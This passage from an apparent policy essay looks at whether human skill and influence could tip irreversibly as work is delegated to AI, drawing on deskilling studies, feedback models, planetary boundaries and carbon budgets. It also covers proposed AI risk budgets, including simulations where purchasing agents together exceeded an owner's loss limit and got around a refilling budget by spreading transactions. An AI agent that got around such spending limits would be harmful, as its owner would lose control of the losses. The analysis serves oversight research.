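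A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone has lost their skill, however, the value of AI-assisted work has to fall to about 0.32 before the population gives up AI. Anyone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill and is likely to go back to it before relearning much. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for giving up AI to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't change either threshold, but faster forgetting makes it easier for the population to become dependent when the value is between the two. Retraining people who want to stop using AI should therefore help recovery more than designing tools that slow forgetting.

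A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can have a lasting effect. In simulations, Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 and later returned it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, every population went back to working mostly without AI, but when it lasted 17, none did. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, 17 units would be roughly four months.

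Anyone looking only at averages could miss the danger. In Lambiotte's model, populations with 70% adoption and the same average skill ended up in opposite states, depending on whether the skill belonged mostly to people who used AI or to those who didn't. Like Park and colleagues' threshold, these figures come from a model, and Lambiotte has not calibrated it to data.

### What has happened to people's skills

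People lose skills they don't use. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the average loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. There is less evidence that using AI at work has this effect.

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done before and 22.4% of those done after.

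The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections, including differences between the two groups of patients. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for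 differences between individual doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work was measured. If so, the skill comes back, which is evidence against a tipping point at this level of use. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. AI also had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

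Experiments outside medicine have found effects over short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, the people who had used it did worse and gave up more readily. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), making AI help cheaper led people to ask for more of it, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some may have asked because they were already weaker at the puzzles.

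These two experiments mostly measure how well people learn or how hard they try right after getting help, which is different from losing an established skill. None of the studies can show a tipping point, because each compares people with and without AI rather than testing different levels of use.

### Feedback between the economy, culture and the state

A loss of human influence could also reinforce itself between institutions, even if individuals kept their skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state might correct the economy, or culture might correct the state, can spread harm as easily as prevent it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

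They also argue that using one system to repair another can shift the burden. If governments regulated culture to protect people from manipulation by AI, they would gain power over what citizens hear and say, which could weaken democracy. If citizens instead got more direct power over the state, the state would be more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

Expectations can start the process before AI is able to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a firm expects AI to take over its accounts in five years, it has little reason to train accountants now, and students have little reason to choose accountancy. The resulting shortage makes the firm more likely to need AI.

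Whether such effects add up to a tipping point depends on their strength. Suppose each point of influence that people lose in the economy weakens the state and culture enough that people lose another half-point in the economy. The losses shrink with each round (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) and add up to 2 points. If each point led to another 0.9, the total would be 10 points, which is much worse but still limited. For the loss to continue until something else stopped it, each point would have to lead to at least one more.

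Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think the feedback is positive but do not estimate its size. Public resistance of the kind Jedlička describes would reduce it. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, despite the industry's economic power. The feedback might also grow stronger as people lose influence, and if each loss began to cause a further loss larger than itself, that would be a tipping point.

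### Threats that weaken the response

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a more general loop, in which a threat reduces the capacity to respond to it. When organised crime takes over a city, it intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes the next crime harder to stop. The essay divides the capacity to respond into recognising the problem, being able to act on it, and coordinating with others. AI could affect all three, for example if officials relied on AI systems to judge whether they were relying on AI too much.

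The essay claims that the point of no return typically comes well before the loss is complete. To see why this is plausible, suppose a city has 100 honest police officers and needs 20 to break up a new gang. As the gang grows, the city needs more officers but has fewer honest ones left. If it needs 60 by the time only 50 remain, it can no longer win on its own, even though half of its force is still honest.

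The essay adds that people usually can't tell exactly when they pass this point. One likely reason is that they don't know how much capacity they will need to stop the threat. They can find out by trying, but by then it may be too late.

The essay acknowledges that it has no tight argument that existential risks generally follow this pattern. Its examples, which include HIV, cults and toxic workplaces, illustrate the loop but don't show how often such threats get out of control. Many companies and cities do recover. But some recoveries depend on outside help, as when a family gets someone out of a cult, and humanity as a whole would have no outsider to turn to.

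### A cliff or a slope

The loss may instead be smooth, with no threshold, and Lambiotte's model can produce this result too. AI-assisted work may lose value as more people use the same tools and produce similar work. If this effect is strong enough, and people keep their habits long enough for their skills to adjust, the two stable states disappear. AI use then rises gradually with its benefits, and the same people would go back if the benefits fell.

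A country's loss could also be gradual if each profession had its own tipping point. If translators reached theirs one year and accountants three years later, the national average would decline in small steps.

A smooth loss, with no tipping point, could still be severe. It would have no natural threshold marking where the danger begins, so people would have to choose any threshold themselves, as they did with 2°C.

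Researchers could test whether people lose skills gradually or at a threshold by giving similar groups different amounts of AI help and testing them later without it. If the loss is gradual, scores would fall steadily as help increases, while a threshold would produce a sudden drop. In Krakauer's model of tool use, the drop comes when a tool is available at about 38% of the maximum level for people who never learned the skill, and at about 87% for well-trained people, so testing both kinds of people would be especially informative.

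Krakauer also proposes increasing and then decreasing the availability of AI for the same people. If they had less skill at a given level of availability during the decrease than during the increase, that would suggest hysteresis. He considers the existing evidence for two stable states indirect.

The researchers would have to make the changes slowly, because people who are still relearning their skills could be mistaken for people who are trapped. In one set of Lambiotte's simulations, the population switched to AI when AI's value reached 0.86 and switched back when it fell to 0.45. When the value changed about 30 times as fast, the switches came at 1.11 and 0.19. Holding the value steady at each level until people's skills stopped changing would remove most of this distortion.

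### Early warnings for institutions

Park and colleagues suggest watching whether measures of skill recover more slowly and vary more, the signs climate scientists look for in ice sheets and forests. A hospital could track how often its doctors miss something when they work without AI, and a tax office could record how long its staff take to restore normal service after an AI system fails.

The statistics would be hard to use, because institutions produce few comparable measurements. With two years of monthly figures, chance alone could easily move an estimate of autocorrelation by 0.4 in either direction. Every new AI model or change of management could alter the pattern. The method is also unreliable when pressure rises quickly, and AI may improve faster than an institution can retrain its staff.

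AI could also hide the warning. If it corrected people's mistakes, an agency's results would become steadier as its staff lost their skills, so variance would fall when, under the theory, it should rise. Researchers would need to measure the work people do without AI.

A reversal test would measure recovery directly. An agency could switch off an AI system for a day every few months and time how long staff take to clear the backlog. If that took two days at first and nine days two years later, managers would know the agency was losing its ability to cope without the system. They would not know whether a tipping point was near, because recovery would also slow if skill were declining smoothly.

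## Could planetary boundaries be copied for AI?

People can agree on a limit short of anywhere a tipping point might be, even if they don't know where it is. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) set such limits for nine processes that keep the Earth roughly as it has been for the past 10,000 years. People developed farming and cities during this warm, stable period, called the Holocene. The team of 29 scientists, which included Schellnhuber and Lenton, called the area within all nine limits a "safe operating space" for humanity.

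### The method, using carbon dioxide

Researchers set a planetary boundary in four steps. They choose a process that matters to the whole planet, such as the climate, and then a control variable, a measurable quantity that represents the process. Next they estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range of values within which dangerous change might begin, and set the boundary at the cautious end of that zone.

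One control variable for climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. To estimate the zone, Rockström and colleagues used evidence from the past 65 million years, during which carbon dioxide fell and the planet cooled. The Earth seems to have been largely free of ice until the concentration dropped to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. If it rose back to between 350 and 550 ppm, some of the large ice sheets might eventually disappear. The cautious end of that range is 350 ppm, and the air already contained about 387 ppm in 2009.

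According to *Planetary Boundaries*, an online guide from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, the 350 ppm limit on carbon dioxide is above the pre-industrial 280 ppm because it reflects how much change a Holocene-like climate can tolerate. Rockström and colleagues cite two estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled: about 3°C from fast feedbacks alone, and about 6°C with slow ones such as shrinking ice sheets. By a rough calculation, these imply about 1 and 1.9°C of warming at 350 ppm, and about 2.1 and 4.1°C at 450 ppm. Of these two levels, only 350 ppm keeps warming below 2°C, and it does so on both estimates.

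The carbon dioxide boundary may be stricter than necessary. The ancient evidence shows the concentration at which ice sheets formed as carbon dioxide fell, but existing ice sheets might survive at a higher concentration because of hysteresis. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty.

By 2015 the researchers had narrowed the zone to 350–450 ppm, according to a summary from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The boundary stayed at the cautious end, 350 ppm, but the high-risk zone now began at 450 ppm instead of 550. In 2025 the concentration was 423 ppm, according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. That is 37% of the way through the original zone, but 73% of the way through the narrower one.

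### From three crossed boundaries to seven

The researchers counted three crossed boundaries in 2009 and four in 2015 (Future Earth's *Updated planetary boundaries framework shows four of nine boundaries now crossed*). The 2023 update, *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, raised the count to six. The count is seven in the Potsdam institute's newest annual assessment, the Planetary Health Check (2026).

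| Year | Crossed | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | Climate change, biodiversity loss, nitrogen cycle |
| 2015 | 4 | Land use |
| 2023 | 6 | Freshwater, synthetic chemicals and similar substances |
| 2026 | 7 | Ocean acidification, first crossed in the 2025 edition |

Climate, biodiversity, nutrient flows and synthetic substances are now in the high-risk zone, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. Pressure on all seven transgressed boundaries is still increasing (Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026)). The ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their global limits.

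The increase in the number of boundaries crossed between 2009 and 2026 overstates how much the planet changed, because the researchers also changed what they measured. In 2009 they had no limit for chemical pollution, so they could not count it as crossed. They first measured land use by the share of land under crops, and later by how much of the original forest remained. Conditions did get worse, as the rise in carbon dioxide shows, but a reader can't tell from the count alone how much of the increase reflects worsening conditions.

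### Boundaries without tipping points

Rockström and colleagues distinguished thresholds, which are features of the Earth, from boundaries, which are "human-determined values". Several of their boundaries have no known global tipping point. They thought a global tipping point was unlikely for land use, and did not know whether one existed for nitrogen, airborne particles or chemical pollution. They expected local and regional thresholds for biodiversity. They still wanted global limits, because many local collapses can add up to a worldwide problem, and because losing forests or species can make other systems, such as the climate, less stable.

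Even a precise physical threshold doesn't determine where the boundary should be. As seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, it becomes harder for corals and shellfish to build with aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. Chemists measure this with a saturation value, and unprotected aragonite dissolves when it is below 1. The average for surface water was 3.44 before industrialisation and about 2.9 in 2009. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial value, or about 2.75, and called the 80% figure a "subjective value". They put the boundary well above 1 because corals suffer long before their skeletons dissolve and polar waters will fall to 1 before the average does.

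In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013), Barry Brook and colleagues questioned whether land ecosystems have a global tipping point. They argued that individual lakes and forests can tip, but that continents are only weakly connected, and both the pressures and the responses vary from place to place. The combined change would therefore probably be smooth. On this view, no particular level of global change marks a threshold, and a worldwide total does not show where the damage is happening.

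José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm were harsher in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), calling the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity vague and saying it encouraged harmful policies. A limit can look like permission to cause damage up to the line. In 2009, for example, crops covered about 12% of the world's ice-free land and the boundary was 15%. A government could have taken this as room to clear more land, even rainforest.

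Rockström and several of his co-authors replied that same year that their framework does not assume a tipping point behind every boundary. The 2009 paper supports them, and it describes the limits as "rough, first estimates only". The reply answers the scientific complaint better than the one about policy, because any limit set above the present level leaves room for further increases, whatever its designers intended. This matters less for carbon dioxide, which was already over its boundary when the researchers proposed it.

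### Who sets the limits and who gets what share

Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how far to stay from danger involves judgements about how societies choose to deal with risk. But no society had asked them to make those judgements, and all 29 researchers worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Australia. Governments removed a reference to planetary boundaries from the draft text of the UN's 2012 Rio conference, partly because some poorer countries feared the concept would push aside their economic development.

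Like the 2°C target, a planetary boundary does not set limits for individual countries. In *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, a study for the Swiss environment office, Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021) note that the boundaries were not designed for smaller scales and that translating them is "highly normative". Researchers have tried dividing them according to equality, responsibility for past damage, ability to pay, and sovereignty (usually meaning in proportion to current use).

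The principle used to divide a global limit can matter more than the limit itself. Suppose two countries with equal populations use 75 and 25 units of a resource, and natural science puts the global limit at 80. If they divide the limit equally, each gets 40, so the first must cut its use by almost half while the second can increase its use by 60%. If they divide it in proportion to current use, they get 60 and 20, and both must cut by a fifth.

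A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it, but taking water from a dry river basin does more harm than taking it from a wet one. Kulionis and colleagues therefore combine global shares of water with limits for individual basins.

### Three limits for human influence

A version of planetary boundaries for gradual disempowerment could have one limit each for the economy, the state and culture. The control variable for the state might be the share of government decisions that AI systems make and that staff could not go back to making within a month. For the economy, it might be the share of such decisions in essential services such as electricity and payments. For culture, it might be the share of widely read news that AI systems produce without a human editor. Each limit would sit below the lowest level at which people might be unable to recover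 their influence.

One advantage of copying the planetary boundaries method for AI is that nobody would first have to prove that a tipping point exists. Researchers set the boundary for land use without such proof.

Rockström and colleagues set each planetary boundary on the assumption that none of the others has been crossed, because crossing one can make another stricter. Limits on AI would also depend on one another. A government might safely delegate much of its tax work to AI while human journalists are able to investigate mistakes. If AI systems produced most of the news, the safe level of delegation in the tax office would probably be lower. Regulators working separately could each approve a level that was safe only if the limits in other areas held.

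The objection about permission would be stronger here than for carbon dioxide. If a government set the limit at 30% when most agencies were at 10%, an agency under pressure to save money could treat 30% as a target. The limit could then speed up delegation in its first years.

### Estimating the zone without past collapses

Choosing the control variables would be difficult, but the method would first fail at the next step, estimating the zone of uncertainty. Even if researchers could measure delegation perfectly, they have no record of societies losing their influence to AI from which to estimate the level at which recovery becomes impossible. For carbon dioxide, they could use evidence from a time when Earth had no ice sheets. Rentier states are only a partial comparison, because they still need people to run them.

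Without such a record, the rule of choosing the cautious end of the zone stops being useful, because whoever is willing to name the lowest number sets the limit. If one expert thinks the point of no return could lie between 40 and 70% delegation and another thinks it could be as low as 5%, the cautious limit is 5%. It would fall to 2% if a third expert considered that possible. For carbon dioxide, by contrast, someone proposing 290 ppm would have to explain why the ice sheets lasted through the Holocene at about that level.

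Rockström and colleagues could also use the Holocene as a reference state that was clearly tolerable. Copying this for AI would mean returning to the level of delegation before modern AI, which was close to zero. The carbon dioxide boundary is 25% above the pre-industrial level, but a delegation limit 25% above its historical level would still be close to zero. It would prohibit most current uses of AI, including many that people could easily reverse.

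Models of skill loss, such as those by Park and colleagues and by Lambiotte, can't yet provide a reliable limit, because a modeller could get a wide range of limits by changing untested assumptions.

Small failures are a more promising source of evidence. Ecologists know that lakes can tip because they have seen it happen many times, and Rockström and colleagues used such local changes to justify global limits. Governments could build a similar record through reversal tests, in which agencies try to take back the work they have delegated to AI. If 200 agencies did this, and failures were rare below 30% delegation but common above 50%, the zone for a single agency would be about 30 to 50%, and its cautious limit would be 30%. The national limit might have to be lower, because all the agencies could need the same few trained people in a crisis.

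### The doughnut applied to AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose using the existing environmental boundaries to guide AI development. They use the Doughnut, a two-ring diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. The outer ring represents the planetary boundaries, and the inner ring represents a social foundation of needs such as health, education and energy. An economy is in the "safe and just space" between the rings when everyone has enough and resource use stays within the planetary boundaries.

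To show how this might work, they compare global conditions in 2022 with a hypothetical future in which AI is widely used. In that future, health, education, energy access and connectivity improve, but employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. AI reduces the pressure from land clearing and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. These changes are assumptions chosen to illustrate the diagram, not evidence of what AI will do. Because the Doughnut sets a separate minimum for each need, it could stop a government from presenting better health care as compensation for higher unemployment.

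O'Neill and colleagues also recommend capping computing power and the energy data centres use. Such caps would limit AI's use of resources, but not necessarily delegation. If AI systems became twice as efficient, they could take over twice as much work under the same cap.

Their scenario leaves out relative disempowerment. Raworth's social foundation includes political voice, but this is not one of the needs that AI changes in the scenario. If AI systems ran the economy well, met everyone's needs and stayed within the planetary boundaries, the diagram could show complete success even though people no longer decided anything important. O'Neill and colleagues worry about this elsewhere in the paper, where they recommend AI tools that people control rather than agents that make decisions for them.

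The inner ring could include a minimum level of human influence. For example, every essential public service could be required to have enough trained staff to run without AI for a month. Officials could set this minimum by asking how long a service might need to operate during an AI failure, much as they decide how much emergency fuel a hospital should store. They would not need to estimate the point at which society as a whole could no longer recover.

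## Could delegation to AI have a budget, as carbon does?

The planetary boundary for carbon dioxide limits how much of the gas is in the air at any one time, whereas a carbon budget is the total amount that people can still emit over time with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated level. Governments can add up emissions, so a budget turns a temperature target into a quantity they can count and, in principle, share out.

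A budget for delegation would limit how much more work people could hand over to AI before they lost too much influence. Carbon budgets work only because carbon dioxide affects the temperature in an unusually simple way, so a delegation budget would work only if delegation affected people's influence in an equally simple way.

### Why the total is what counts

In 2009 three groups of researchers reported that warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on how much people have emitted in total, and very little on when. Matthews, Gillett and colleagues, in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, estimated 1.0 to 2.1°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon (about 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide). Allen, Frame and colleagues, in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, found that emitting a trillion tonnes of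 carbon in total would most likely cause peak warming of about 2°C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9°C.

The third group, Meinshausen and colleagues, expressed the result as a risk in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2°C*. Emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would give about a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would raise it to about 50%.

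Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Extra carbon dioxide traps less additional heat when the air already contains a lot of it. Going from 280 to 420 parts per million traps about as much additional heat as going from 420 to 630, although the second increase is 50% larger. But the oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total rises, so more of each later tonne stays in the air.

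The timing of emissions matters little for a similar reason. After emissions stop, the ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which tends to cool the surface. The deep ocean also takes up less heat as it warms, which tends to warm the surface. These effects roughly balance, so the surface temperature stays fairly level for decades.

The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Emitting 40 billion tonnes a year for ten years would therefore add about 0.18°C by 2050, whether people did it in the 2030s or the 2040s.

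The estimate also fits past warming reasonably well. People emitted roughly 2,640 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2025, which implies about 1.2°C of warming. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, according to the Hungarian news report *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (Portfolio, 2026). Methane and other greenhouse gases account for the difference, after allowing for the cooling effect of particles in polluted air.

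If warming follows the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, any limit on warming implies a limit on that total. Cutting emissions in half would then only slow the warming. To stop it, people have to emit no more carbon dioxide than they remove.

### How much carbon dioxide is left

Suppose people want to limit further warming to 0.1°C, and the effect of other gases doesn't change. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, they could emit about 222 billion tonnes more. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) puts total emissions for 2026 at 43.3 billion tonnes, so this budget would last about five years at that rate. At the ends of the IPCC's range for warming per tonne, the budget would be about 160 or 370 billion tonnes, enough for four to nine years.

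The newest budgets come from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers that reports on emissions every year. Portfolio reports that, from the start of 2027, people can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. The budget is 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. At current rates, the three budgets would last a little under 4, about 12 and about 24 years.

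The Global Carbon Project estimated that, from January 2026, the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) later estimated 130 billion tonnes for the same date and odds.

The 130 billion tonne figure depends heavily on its inputs. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C before 1.5°C. Future changes in other gases and air pollution should add about 0.10°C, leaving 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 355 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. People had already emitted 213 billion tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 billion. With these rounded inputs, about 135 billion tonnes remain, close to the published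 figure.

Estimates of the remaining carbon budget differ first because they use different probabilities of staying below the limit. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, Climate Change Tracker gives 30 billion tonnes, which people would have emitted before the end of 2026. The budget is smaller for better odds because each tonne may cause more warming than the best estimate. Replacing 0.45 with 0.63 in the calculation above leaves about 34 billion tonnes.

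Other gases matter even more. The 0.10°C figure is based on people cutting methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about 80% between 2020 and 2050. Cutting sulphur dioxide removes some of the pollution that cools the planet. Depending on how far people cut emissions other than carbon dioxide, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole budget for 1.5°C.

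The budget also depends heavily on the estimate of past warming, which varies with how researchers reconstruct the temperature of 1850–1900. If the world had warmed by 0.05°C more than they think, the budget would shrink by about 110 billion tonnes. Climate Change Tracker gave a budget of 130 billion tonnes, the same as a year earlier, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the meantime. Researchers had found that warming had increased less than they expected, and this revision largely offset the year's emissions.

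Revisions can also shrink a budget. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The later figure of 130 billion is 370 billion lower, but people emitted only about 250 billion tonnes between the two starting dates. Most of the other 120 billion was cut because researchers revised their estimates of how much cooling the world will lose as the air gets cleaner.

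The Global Carbon Project's figure of 170 billion tonnes is about the average of old and new estimates. The IPCC's budget, less emissions since 2020, would be about 250 billion tonnes in January 2026. Climate Change Tracker's estimate of 130 billion a year earlier would be down to about 88 billion. The average of the two is 169 billion.

The budget for 1.5°C is now so small that these disagreements are as large as the budget. They matter less for 2°C, where an error of 100 billion tonnes is about a tenth of the total. In both cases, researchers agree on the method and can show which input accounts for a difference between estimates.

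### No agreement on who gets what

Governments have never agreed on how to divide the carbon budget. In 2009 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which had helped establish the 2°C limit, proposed giving each country a share according to its population, but governments did not adopt the plan. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge, and no rule requires the pledges to add up to a particular total.

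If the world's 8.3 billion people shared 150 billion tonnes equally, each would get about 18 tonnes. China, with 17% of the world's population, would get about 25 billion tonnes. It emits about 13 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, a third of the world total, so its share would last about two years. If countries instead received shares in proportion to their current fossil emissions, China would get 50 billion tonnes, enough for about four years.

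Counting past emissions changes the result again. The carbon dioxide people have emitted since 1850, plus what remains for 1.5°C, comes to about 2,800 billion tonnes. With about 4% of the world's population, the United States would be entitled to roughly 120 billion tonnes, but it has emitted more than 400 billion from fossil fuels alone. On this basis, it exceeded its share decades ago and has a carbon debt to the rest of the world.

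Until governments choose between these methods, none of them is answerable for a particular part of the budget.

### A budget for a skill that only decays

A simple model shows what would have to be true for delegation to have a budget. Let S be the skill a population has left, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none), and let D be the share of the work that it delegates to AI. Suppose people lose skill when they delegate and never regain it:

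S′ = −aDS

S′ is how fast skill changes, and a is the rate of loss under full delegation. If a is 0.2 a year, a population with full skill that delegates everything loses it at 20% a year at first, and more slowly as less remains. The solution is

S = e^(−aT)

where T is total delegation, measured in years of full delegation. The date doesn't appear in the formula. One year of full delegation leaves 82% of the skill, and so do ten years in which people delegate a tenth of the work.

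In this case a budget works exactly. To keep at least half of its skill, a population can delegate fully for about 3.5 years in total. It can use those years all at once or spread them over 35 years at 10% delegation. After that it has to stop delegating for good, as carbon dioxide emissions have to fall to net zero.

### Recovery breaks the budget

People can usually relearn a skill by practising it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, found no lasting loss among doctors who had used AI. Adding recovery to the model gives

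S′ = −aDS + b(1 − D)(1 − S)

The new term, in which b is the rate of recovery, is largest when people do all the work themselves and have a lot left to relearn. Suppose the population starts with full skill and a and b are both 0.2 a year, values chosen only for illustration. The table compares three ways of distributing the equivalent of five years of full delegation over ten years.

| Delegation over ten years | Final skill without recovery | Final skill with recovery |
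|---|---|---|
| Full for five years, then none | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Half throughout | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| None for five years, then full | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The timing of delegation matters only if people can recover lost skill. If they can, a population that delegates early has time to relearn and ends with twice as much skill as one that delegates the same amount late. A regulator who knew only the total amount of delegation could not tell which outcome to expect, so a budget would fail.

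A population can also go through a dangerous period that the final figure doesn't show. The one that ended at 0.77 had fallen to 0.37 halfway through. If its AI systems had failed in the fifth year, it would have been no better prepared than the population that delegated late was at the end.

Carbon dioxide behaves much like the model without recovery, but methane is closer to the model with recovery. Methane breaks down in the air after about twelve years on average, so the warming it causes depends mostly on how much people have emitted recently. A limit on annual emissions therefore makes more sense than a fixed total for all time, and something similar is true of delegation.

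If D stays constant in the model and a equals b, skill eventually settles at 1 − D. A population that delegates 30% of the work will eventually have 70% of its skill, and can continue delegating 30% indefinitely without losing more. The limit should therefore be on how much people delegate at any one time. That limit depends on how fast people forget and relearn. If they forget twice as fast as in this example but relearn at the same rate, they have to keep delegation below about 18% to retain 70% of the skill.

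Some losses may still be permanent enough for a budget to be useful. If the recovery rate b is only 0.02 a year, delegating early leaves skill at 0.43 and delegating late leaves it at 0.37, so total delegation predicts the result fairly well. Recovery might be that slow if the last people who could teach a skill had retired, or if a government had closed the college that trained air traffic controllers. A country could sensibly limit such closures, because it could not count on reversing them within a few years.

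This model treats delegation as something a government can set, so it omits a feedback in the model by Park and colleagues, where people delegate more as they lose skill. That feedback gives history even more influence on the outcome. This model also covers only the loss of skill, but people may lose the right to make decisions while keeping all their skills.

A total would also mislead by hiding how delegation is spread across professions. Suppose a country has ten professions of equal size. If it delegates half of the work in each, the model predicts that all ten will eventually keep half of their skill. If it delegates everything in five and nothing in the other five, the national total is the same, but the first five will eventually have nobody who can do the work. A tonne of carbon dioxide saved in one country offsets a tonne emitted in another, but skilled translators can't replace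 missing nurses. Any ceiling would have to apply to each kind of work separately.

### What existing AI budgets count

Several researchers have proposed budgets for AI, but none for delegation. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer treat its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, as a budget. This level is preferably expressed as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity over a period such as a year. The developer can divide the budget among the capabilities it wants to build. A developer that concentrates on programming, for instance, might assign a large part to the risk that criminals will use its models for cyberattacks.

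The developer has to turn the budget into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model scores 60% on a cybersecurity test. The developer must then protect the model to a specified standard that keeps the chance of it causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't meet the standard, it has to pause development. They concede that linking test scores to real damage is still difficult.

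They also say that regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process. The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind.

This budget renews every year, so a developer that uses all of it in 2027 can use the same amount again in 2028. It also applies to each company separately. If ten developers each kept to a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year would be almost 10%.

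*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) addresses a similar problem among AI agents with the same owner. Suppose an owner can tolerate $250,000 of losses in a day and has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. A supplier's price alert prompts them all to buy at once. Each order is within its limit, but together they put far more at risk than the owner wanted.

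Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a budget shared by an owner's agents. Before an agent acts, software outside its control estimates how much of the possible loss would remain after refunds and other remedies. The software charges that amount to the budget and blocks the action if the budget would run out. In 300 simulations with only individual limits, the agents exceeded the owner's limit every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average, but they never exceeded it with the shared budget.

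Of the AI proposals, this one comes closest to a carbon budget, because it keeps a running total and counts only what people can't get back. But the budget refills after each period. In one test, agents spread a series of transactions over three periods, and 72% of the series got through. Refilling makes sense for daily trading but would be a serious weakness in a limit on slow, permanent losses. The budget also depends on correct estimates of how hard each purchase is to reverse. When a shared event made many purchases harder to reverse at once, the agents went over the limit in 59% of runs, even though their recorded total was still within it.

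Bank regulation offers a different model. Under Basel III, the international rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank with riskier assets has to hold more capital. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes safety buffers for AI systems that companies use internally. The main measure multiplies the computing power used to train a system by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it acts and one for how many other systems and people it can affect. A system that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach would count for a tenth of its computing power. The higher the result, the more testing and independent auditing the system would need, and the more slowly the company might have to deploy it.

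The buffers would tighten when AI capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed. Of these proposals, only this one is meant to detect risks building up across many companies. But Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous, the autonomy scores would stay the same. Relative scores help a regulator compare companies, but they would not show a gradual change across the whole industry, just as a thermometer reset to zero every year would not show global warming.

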